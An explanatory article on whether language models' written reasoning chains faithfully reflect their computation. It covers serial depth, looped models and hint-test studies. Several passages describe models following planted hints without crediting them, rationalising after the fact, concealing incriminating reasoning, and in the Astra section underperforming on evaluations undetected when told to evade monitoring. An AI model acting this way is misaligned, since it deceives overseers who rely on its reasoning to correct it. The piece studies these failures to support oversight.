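# Focused Reasoning Chains in AI Models and Whether Written Reasoning Reflects the Actual Computation

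## What is a reasoning chain, and what would make it faithful?

A chain of thought, or reasoning chain, is the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, a model adding a long list of numbers may write out the terms, keep a running total and recheck a line that looks wrong before it gives the answer. Users read these chains to see how a model reached its answer, and safety researchers read them for signs of misbehaviour. The text often does not describe what produced the answer, though both groups assume that it does. Since about 2023, researchers have produced a large literature on measuring this gap and trying to close it.

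Developers train and prompt models to write short, orderly and relevant reasoning chains. These chains are easier to read, but they aren't necessarily more accurate accounts of the computation behind the answer. To ask whether they are, we need some idea of what that computation is.

### From hidden states to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To write each token, it processes all the text so far, including the user's prompt and its own output, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, so the model runs once for each token in its answer.

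The work inside a round happens in hidden states. For each token position the model computes a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, and updates the list layer by layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as a simple addition:

state after this layer = state before it + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward update works on the position's own numbers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final state into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

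Every token in a chain is thus sampled at the end of a long calculation, most of which leaves no trace in the text. The model has no mechanism that checks a sentence like "I tried 7 and it divides evenly" against what its layers computed. Once written, the sentence becomes part of the input, and attention can draw on it when the model writes the answer. But attention can also take the answer directly from the prompt. So a chain of thought can look the same whether or not it contributed to the answer.

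### How models came to write chains

Users first got models to write chains of thought by putting a few worked examples in the prompt or adding "Let's think step by step", which made the models better at multi-step problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and safety institutes, notes a weakness of these prompted chains, which are subject to the same pressure to appear helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes.

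Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made one. The company began with a pretrained model and a template that asked for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The model made repeated attempts at problems with checkable answers. A rule-based program rewarded correct final answers and adherence to the format, and training made the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely. Apart from the small reward for format, the program scored only the final answer and not the reasoning, an approach called outcome-based reinforcement learning.

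During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning chains grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose sharply.

Rewarding right answers had not made the chains easy to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore added training on thousands of examples in a conversational, human-like style, and trained the model to keep to one language. The first version in the new style dropped to 59.0% on the same examination, which the team thought was partly because the set of examples was small. Later rounds of training raised the final model's score to 79.8%.

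Rewarding correct answers does not select for accurate self-description either, because any chain that precedes a correct answer earns the reward, even if it had no bearing on that answer. Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement, because training that never scores the chain puts little pressure on the model to leave out incriminating material. They warn that developers could lose this advantage by shaping the chain directly, for instance by rewarding shorter chains, valid steps or a certain style, which are more or less the qualities of a tidy chain. Such training might make the chain a less faithful record of how the model produces its answers.

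### The raw chain, the summary and the explanation

People use the phrase "visible reasoning" for three different texts. The raw chain is the full sequence of tokens the model writes before its answer. A summary condenses the raw chain for display. An explanation is the part of the final answer where the model gives the user its reasons. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank these by distance from the hidden states and note that each step away can lose information or add distortion. A summary may leave out hedging and backtracking, which makes the reasoning seem more coherent and less shaky than it was. An explanation may favor clarity, company policy or persuasion over accuracy.

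Customers of the largest American developers usually receive only a summary of the reasoning chain, or no reasoning text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain, that a different model writes the summary, and that recent models send no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe similar arrangements, with optional summaries. DeepSeek, by contrast, sends customers the chain itself in a separate field, according to its *Thinking Mode*.

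An example in OpenAI's guide shows how far apart these texts can be. A user asks for the capital of France. The summary mentions adding a hint of the city's charm and keeping the answer brief. The answer is one sentence naming Paris. A customer cannot check whether the raw chain contained any of this, or what else it contained. Because a summary leaves out most of the wandering, the orderly reasoning that readers see from a commercial model may be the summariser's work. The question of faithfulness concerns the raw chain, which is why researchers outside the companies do so much of their work on models with downloadable weights.

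### Focused, legible, plausible, faithful, monitorable

A chain is focused if nearly every step supports the answer, with few digressions, repetitions or abandoned attempts. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) defines "supports" precisely by drawing the chain as a graph. Each step is a point, with arrows running to it from a minimal set of earlier steps that, together with the question, are enough to derive it. A step is answer-reaching if a path of arrows leads from it to the final answer, and off-path otherwise. Focus differs from brevity, since a long proof may need every line and even a three-line chain can include an irrelevant one.

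Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade legibility from 0 to 4. Under their rubric, a chain can get full marks even if it is confused or goes down wrong paths, provided a person can follow it. They graded chains from five reasoning models on hard questions that the models had answered correctly, and each model averaged above 97% of the maximum score. The grader described some of the chains that lost marks as "repetitive and circular". Lack of focus reduced legibility a little, but most of these chains were still legible.

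The most important distinction is between plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. The paper concerns methods for explaining the decisions of language-processing systems, such as heat-maps over the words of the input. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations and then produces fluent reasons for another component's decisions. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge reads it alongside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

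Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's arguments apply directly to chains of thought. The first is that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. They can only rate its plausibility, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. The second is that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. Suppose a heat-map highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would trust the sensible-looking maps, but none of the highlights would reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that because every explanation simplifies, it will differ from the model on some inputs. They therefore want researchers to establish how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful.

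A chain of thought differs from the detached generator in that the model writes the chain itself, before the answer, and can use it. This makes a faithful chain possible but doesn't guarantee one. The model may have already settled on an answer when it begins the chain. In that case the chain is post-hoc rationalisation, reasoning written to justify a conclusion reached some other way, even though it appears before the answer.

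Monitorability is how well an observer who reads only the chain can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test. It depends on the observer as well as the chain. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge another model's analysis of a possible security flaw in some code. The jury saw the code, the model's chain and answer, and the reference answer. In one case it unanimously accepted an argument about a memory overflow that human experts rejected as technically wrong. For the study's main model, the jury matched the human verdicts in 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Such a failure is evidence about the jury and doesn't settle whether the chain was faithful. In their other experiment, a monitor correctly identified the answers that an authority's hint had changed, but a rule that used only the final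 answer did equally well, so the result is no evidence that the chain helped.

Because the computation is hard to observe, many researchers measure a stand-in for faithfulness. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, use simulatability, which is how much the chain helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Two papers that report on "faithfulness" may therefore have measured different things. Researchers who study summarisation or question answering from documents often use "faithful" for a different property, which is that the source documents support the text. A model can quote its sources correctly in a chain that had nothing to do with its answer, and it can also misread a document, act on the misreading and record both accurately.

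### Three conditions

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break faithfulness into parts that are easier to test. They picture information travelling from the prompt to the answer. It can go by way of the chain, or it can take a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the chain. A faithful chain has to meet three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer. Someone who had only the chain could work out what the answer will be.
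- **Completeness:** the chain contains everything in the prompt that mattered. Someone who has the chain learns nothing more about the answer by looking at the prompt.
- **Necessity:** the model uses the chain. Alter the chain and the answer changes.

None of these properties implies the others. A chain can be sufficient without being necessary if it points clearly to the answer but the model ignores it. A model can also rely on its chain but leave out a part of the prompt that influenced its answer. Establishing necessity requires changing the chain and observing the effect on the answer, because reading the chain is not enough.

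### One question, four chains

Suppose a user writes, "Is 91 prime? My maths teacher says it isn't." The teacher is right, since 91 is 7 times 13. In describing a 2025 experiment with planted hints, Anthropic compares this kind of prompt to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. If the note influenced the student's choice, a student giving an honest account of their reasoning would mention it.

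Here are two invented chains for the question. The first is tidy:

> To test whether 91 is prime, we can try the primes up to its square root, about 9.5. It is odd, its digits add up to 10, and it does not end in 0 or 5, so 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. But 7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime.

The second is a mess:

> 91 looks prime. Ends in 1, like 31 and 61. By 3? 9 + 1 is 10, no. 11? 8 × 11 is 88, no. Is it a square? No, 81 then 100. Small primes again. 7 × 12 is 84, and 7 more is 91. So 7 × 13. Not prime.

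Suppose one model, A, gets its answer from the arithmetic, so it would still have found the factor and answered no if the teacher had called 91 prime. Another model, B, gets its answer from the teacher's remark and writes arithmetic to match. If the teacher had called 91 prime, B would have agreed, probably with a line claiming that 7 does not divide 91.

A and B can write the same tidy chain, word for word, but only A's is faithful, because only A's conclusion depends on those lines. In both cases each line supports the conclusion and every statement is true, so a number theorist could check B's chain and find nothing wrong.

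The messy chain is faithful when it comes from A. The hunch about numbers ending in 1, the attempt at 11 and the check for squares didn't lead to the answer, but A did go through them and the text records it. Cutting them would make the chain more focused but a worse record of what happened. The same chain is unfaithful when it comes from B, because the false starts look like honest effort but played no part in producing B's answer.

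B's chain passes the sufficiency test, because a stranger who saw only the chain would conclude that 91 is not prime. It fails the completeness test because it omits the teacher's remark, which decided the answer. It also fails the necessity test. If we replaced "7 × 13 = 91" with "7 does not divide 91 either", B would still answer no, whereas A would switch to yes.

B could have written a chain that was both tidy and faithful: "The teacher says it isn't prime, and a maths teacher would know. Not prime." This is a weak mathematical argument, but the chain would be faithful because it accurately describes what produced the answer.

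A real model may fall somewhere between A and B. The teacher's remark might only keep it searching after 2, 3 and 5 have failed, when it would otherwise have answered "prime", and the model would then reach its answer through the arithmetic. In that case the chain is necessary but incomplete. A yes-or-no verdict cannot describe this sort of case, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

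### Why developers want tidy chains

Keeping a reasoning chain focused saves money and time. OpenAI says its reasoning models may write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a problem. It bills these as output although the customer never sees them, and Anthropic and Google also charge for the full chain even where they return only a summary. Each token also takes time, since it requires another run of the model. Much of this money and time is wasted, and Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still overthought simple questions. A focused chain also gives a person or program checking it less to read.

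A stronger hypothesis is that when developers get a model to leave out digressions, repetitions and abandoned attempts, the remaining text describes more accurately what produced the answer. One argument for this is that the answer doesn't depend on padding, so removing it should raise the share of the chain that matters. A model limited to fewer tokens may also have to make use of each one.

There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe a common worry that length pressure, meaning any training signal that rewards shorter reasoning or cuts off long reasoning, will remove important justification along with the filler. They add that the length needed for an honest explanation varies a great deal: explaining a complex medical diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, while admitting that a user's suggestion influenced the answer may take one sentence. Abandoned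 attempts can also be part of how the model reached its answer. And tidying the chain of a model like B makes its rationalisation neater but no more truthful. For the hypothesis to hold, training for tidy text has to change what the answer depends on, so that models like B become more like A.

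## When does a model have to reason in its text?

Model B could ignore its own arithmetic because the teacher's remark gave it the answer. But when a problem is long enough and the prompt doesn't contain the answer, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so at least part of the chain must contribute to the answer. Korbak and colleagues give this as one of two reasons to think that people can monitor models by reading their chains. The other is that models tend to reason in text even when they don't need to.

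### The serial-depth argument

In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below, at the same position in the text and at earlier positions. Layer 10 can use anything layer 9 has produced up to that point in the text, but nothing from layer 11, even at an earlier word. So if every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, each step has to happen at a higher layer than the last, and the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do within its hidden states.

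A model can return information to its first layer only by writing a token, which the next pass can use as input.

Suppose a model has 64 layers and can do one step per layer, and a task has 200 steps that each depend on the previous one. The first pass reaches step 64, and the model has to write the result as a token. The second pass reaches step 128, the third reaches step 192, and the fourth does the last eight steps and writes the answer. So the model needs at least four passes, with three intermediate results in the text. Padding the text with meaningless dots would not help, because extra positions let the model do more work in parallel, but each one still goes through only 64 layers.

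Four passes is a minimum, since one token carries very little information. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a test model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. One token from that vocabulary conveys at most log₂ 151,936, or about 17, bits. At 16 bits per number, a hidden state takes up 32,768 bits, roughly 1,900 times as much. Even a ten-digit intermediate result needs about 33 bits, so it takes at least two tokens.

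Theorists have proved versions of the argument. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers with a fixed number of layers and low numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems without a chain. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, chains greatly improved accuracy, especially for models with few layers, on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each result is squared to get the next.

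The length of the chain matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, while a chain that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems. On such problems, developers can shorten a chain only so far before the model starts to fail. These results describe how the amount of text needed grows with the size of the problem, but they don't give the number of tokens a particular model needs for a particular question.

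Counting layers is a crude measure for real models, because a single layer does many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead count the basic operations along the longest path between one readable point and the next. They call this count opaque serial depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper limits from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the largest model's limit, so a long prompt does not let the model do much more silent reasoning.

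### Easy tasks and unwritten steps

The argument applies only to tasks that need more sequential steps than the model can fit into one pass, and it is hard to tell which tasks those are. A person would add 200 numbers one at a time, but a network can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in eight rounds. A model may also have memorised the answer. In either case, it can solve the problem in its hidden states regardless of what it writes in the chain. Researchers have found that written steps often make little difference on easy problems, and that probes can sometimes find the answer in the hidden states before it appears in the chain.

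On hard tasks, the argument shows only that the model must write out some of its reasoning. In the 200-step example, the model has to write the results of steps 64, 128 and 192 and the final answer, but it can leave out the other 196 results. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its hidden states. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think many do, particularly those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

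Even when a model needs its text to solve a problem, it may not use the text in the way a reader would understand it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down results they will need in the next interval, leave out most of the working, and perhaps use a private shorthand. The board would be essential to the solution, but an observer could easily misread it.

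Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is a sum of products of earlier ones. A program that adds one number per round writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It uses the earlier numbers to get 42, but it never writes out the calculation (1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1). Another program could compute two numbers per round and write only the second, producing 1, 5, 42.

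A third program could add 10 to each number it records and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still report 42. This record would pass the necessity test, because changing any of the numbers would change the result. But a reader would think the 15 meant fifteen, when the program uses it as five.

The example shows that such codes are possible, but not that language models use them. Korbak and colleagues think models mostly don't, because models first learn to use words by predicting human writing and carry those habits into their chains. Levy and colleagues treat this as a plausible but open hypothesis. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think chains are still mostly readable, but add that the argument from human writing weakens as developers do more training that rewards only useful results.

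Levy and colleagues also raise a problem with tidy chains. The text has to store what the model needs for the next step, but readers also want it to explain what the model is doing. The most useful notes for the model may be redundant or out of order, and forcing them into a smooth English narrative could remove information the model was using.

### Evidence from tasks that require the chain

If the serial-depth argument is right, chains should be most informative when the model cannot do a task without them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this in August 2025 using questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using the clue. Emmons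 and colleagues cite earlier work led by Scott Emmons, which found that sufficiently difficult tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

METR's result depends on the clue being hard to use. A model can follow a maths teacher's remark that 91 isn't prime without working anything out, and it could follow a similar remark on a much harder question without writing about it. The relevant difficulty is that of the steps the model actually takes to reach its answer, which can be easy even when the question is hard. The monitor's task was also fairly modest, because it had to detect only that the model used a clue. It could do this even if the chain gave a poor account of how the model used it.

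### Models that loop before they write

The serial-depth argument assumes that a model runs through its layers once per token. This isn't true of looped transformers, also known as recurrent-depth models, which run the same block of layers several times for each token. Running 64 layers four times gives 256 sequential steps, so the 200-step task would fit within the computation for a single token, with no intermediate results in the text.

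*Looped World Models* (2026) traces the idea of looping back to the Universal Transformer of 2019. Looping is appealing because a model gets more computation out of the same stored parameters. Ouro, a family of looped language models from 2025, matched ordinary models two to three times its size. Another 2025 project, led by Jonas Geiping, improved its model's results by raising the number of loops after training. The operator of a model like that partly controls the amount of unwritten reasoning by choosing the number of loops.

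Continuous latent reasoning changes the model more radically. After each pass, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. This removes both the 17-bit bottleneck and the readable text. The number of sequential steps is then the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of passes, and could reach the thousands.

Added depth weakens the argument, however a developer achieves it. A forum analysis from September 2026, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, notes that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor in principle than a 64-layer model that runs once. But adding loops is an easier way to make a model very deep than adding layers. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculate that the depth of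 open models has grown slowly in recent years. They find no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000 operations, and estimate that even fairly small latent-reasoning models could far exceed that.

Any such figure depends on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a stretch of text at once and revises it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if nobody can interpret what passes between rounds, and at only 1.1 times if people can. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model learned to produce it from human material, even if later training, including heavy penalties on length, has made it illegible. A low score on their measure therefore shows that the model has to use text for long calculations, though people may not be able to follow that text.

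*Solve the Loop* (2026) describes latent reasoning models as fragile and hard to train, and cites a report that a recurrent model can take as much computation to train as an ordinary model ten times its size.

### The reports about OpenAI's Astra

These designs became news in early September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's forthcoming model improved its performance but meant it would reveal less of its "thinking". In Fortune, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth and reported that OpenAI had used it in part of the model. Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

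OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

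Doubling a model's depth would reduce how much it has to write, but the serial-depth argument would still hold. If the 64-layer model in the example had 128 layers, the 200-step task would take two passes instead of four, with one intermediate result in the text instead of three. Sheffield and colleagues also think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

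OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden codes in the chains and took this as a sign that the risk of evasion might be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. The overview doesn't mention recurrent depth. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of the decline is unclear, but they consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth having played a significant part.

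Three days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also warns that recent gains in what models can do without written reasoning cast doubt on the future of monitoring, although its own experiments suggest that training can make chains more informative. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take before it writes, but a better-trained model can do more useful work in each step, so tasks that once required a written chain can stop requiring one even if the architecture stays the same.

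## How often do written reasons leave out what decided the answer?

Many influences on a model's answer are as easy to follow without mentioning them as the maths teacher's remark about 91. They include a user's opinion, an answer key left in a file, and the position of an option in a list. Researchers can't tell from a finished chain which of these decided the answer, but they can plant an influence, check that it changed the answer, and then look for it in the chain.

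### The hint test

This procedure, the hint test, has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question, usually a multiple-choice one, and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". Keep the question only if the model switches to the answer in the cue.
3. Read the chains for the questions that remain and count how many credit the cue.

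The result is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = chains that credit the cue ÷ answers that moved to the cue

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions, and on 300 of them the model switches to the answer the cue suggests. If 90 of those 300 reasoning chains include the cue as a reason for the answer, the rate is 30%. The calculation excludes the other 700 questions because the cue made no visible difference to those answers, so there is no reason for the chains to include it.

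The test checks whether a chain mentions one planted cue. It misses cues that agree with the answer the model would have given anyway. If a model says that 91 is not prime with or without the teacher's remark, the test excludes that question, even if the model stopped calculating once it read the remark.

The test goes back to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of it. Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on the question being tested, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. In their written reasoning, the models argued in detail for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position of the options.

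### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

Those chains came from prompting models without special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some of their hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others were more troubling. In one, the model read that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, was given the answer, and was left to decide whether to use it.

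Anthropic reported that Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time, averaged across all hint types. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised-access message, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

The chains that left out the hint were also substantially longer, on average, than the chains that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to be brief. The team also found that models acknowledged the hint less often on harder questions. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so difficulty could account for both the omissions and the extra length, and the result doesn't establish that short chains are more faithful.

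The same team tried to raise the rate by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, rewarding only correct answers. They expected a model that relied more on its chain to mention more of what influenced it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects, acknowledgement rose by 63% in relative terms, then levelled off at 28%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose by 41% in relative terms, then levelled off at 20%.

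In another experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish. The model argues at length in its reasoning chain that fish is correct and doesn't mention the hint.

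Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was contrived and covered models from only two companies. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without a chain. METR's experiments with harder clues suggest that chains may be more informative when a model has to work to use the clue.

### Twelve open-weight models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to that answer after a hint given in words. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain credited the hint.

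The written reasoning acknowledged what had decided the answer in 69.7% of cases overall. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the spread. In the two families where Young compared an older and a newer model, the newer one had the higher rate. The rate rose from 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89.9% for V3.2-Speciale, and from 56.3% for QwQ-32B to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

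The length of a model's chains didn't predict its score either. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest, with a median of 951 tokens, and credited the hint 84.9% of the time. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and did so 56.9% of the time.

R1's 74.8% is almost twice the figure from Anthropic's experiment. Young suggests three causes: the new hints were more explicit, the available version of R1 may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. However much each contributed, a rate from a hint test applies only to the particular combination of model, hints and judge used.

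How often the chain credited a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was only 35.5% for a claim that the model had picked the same answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, 77.7% for a hint about what an automated grader expected, and 79.4% for an answer from a stolen key. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to discuss rule-breaking, while deference to an authority clashes with training to reason independently. Another possible explanation is that the stolen-key hint included an explicit instruction to use the information, and the model was responding to that instruction. In Anthropic's experiment, R1 credited the more troubling hints less often than average, so the pattern may not be general.

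Young also searched the chains and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint, a cruder method than using the judge model. About 87.5% of chains contained such words, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young sees this difference as suppression. It could also be convention, since a final answer usually gives the reasons for a conclusion and leaves out how the model reached it. In either case, a customer who receives only the answer misses most of the mentions.

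### Helpful hints

Nearly all of these hints were wrong, and a model may be more likely to mention a wrong hint because it conflicts with the model's own working. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested both wrong (harmful) and correct (helpful) hints on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases, but helpful hints in fewer than 2%.

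Helpful hints still affected R1, which rechecked its answer significantly less often when it had one. The ordinary hint test would miss much of this effect, because a model that could solve the puzzle anyway gives the same answer with or without the hint. A user who asks about 91 and passes on a teacher's correct opinion is also giving the model a helpful hint. If R1's behaviour is typical, chains may be least informative about cues in the everyday case where the cue is right.

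### Cues that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message. A model working as an agent also reads emails, files and search results, and any of these can sway it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a set of 5,100 prompts for comparing cues in the user's message with cues in these other sources.

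In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue reveals the user's politics, either in a plain summary or in raw material, such as emails, notes or browsing history, that the model has to infer them from. The same text appears in the user's message in some prompts and in a tool's output in others. Since such questions have no single correct answer, the researchers kept cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue but took a side with it, then checked whether that side matched the cue. They also set a stricter standard for the chain, which had to state an intention to fit the answer to the user's preference, not just mention the preference.

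They tested 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Every model wrote this intention in its chains less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same cue was in the user's message. The models also wrote it less often for raw material than for a summary. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

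A big gap matters less if the model rarely follows tool cues in the first place, as was the case for OLMo. The researchers therefore also calculated how often a model followed a cue without recording the decision:

silent following = share of cues followed × (1 − share of those credited)

A model that follows half of its cues and credits 60% of those leaves the other 40% uncredited, so its rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Tool cues also did worse by this measure on all 15 models, by 3 to 21 points.

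The models could read the cues. When the researchers showed 11 of them the material alone and asked which side it favoured, each was right more than 80% of the time. Gema and colleagues don't know what causes the difference. Training may have taught models to treat tool output as background, or models may report information from users and tools differently, and the judge model may not score both equally well.

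GPT-OSS credited more cues at higher effort settings, where its chains were much longer, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and another large model, Inkling, showed little change. The improvement in GPT-OSS may partly be an artefact, because a longer chain gives the judge more text in which to find a statement of intent. Lewis-Lim and colleagues later used FACE-Eval on models trained for shorter reasoning.

### Telling the model to disclose

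Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether prompts could get 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to disclose hints that always pointed to wrong answers. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning barely raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint, from 20.7% to 21.8%. When Mehta told them to check each question for hints, suggested answers or metadata, and to state whether they would follow what they found, every response in the main experiment mentioned the hint.

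But the instruction had drawbacks. On 220 questions without any hint, 68.2% of responses still reported one. In another comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of responses that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta suggests that discussing the hint made it more prominent.

The figure for false reports is probably too high. Mehta's program counted a response as reporting a hint if it contained words such as "hint", "tag" or "notice", so it could have counted a response that correctly said "I notice no hints here". Mehta did not check the program against human readers. The conditions also used different groups of questions, so harder questions may explain some of the fall in accuracy.

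The 20.7% also isn't comparable to the 25% and 39% from Anthropic's experiment, because Mehta's figure covers every response to a question with a hint, including those where the model ignored the hint. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag in the prompt marked "General Development Plan" as verified. The model answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. That response lowers Mehta's rate, even though the tag had no visible effect on the answer.

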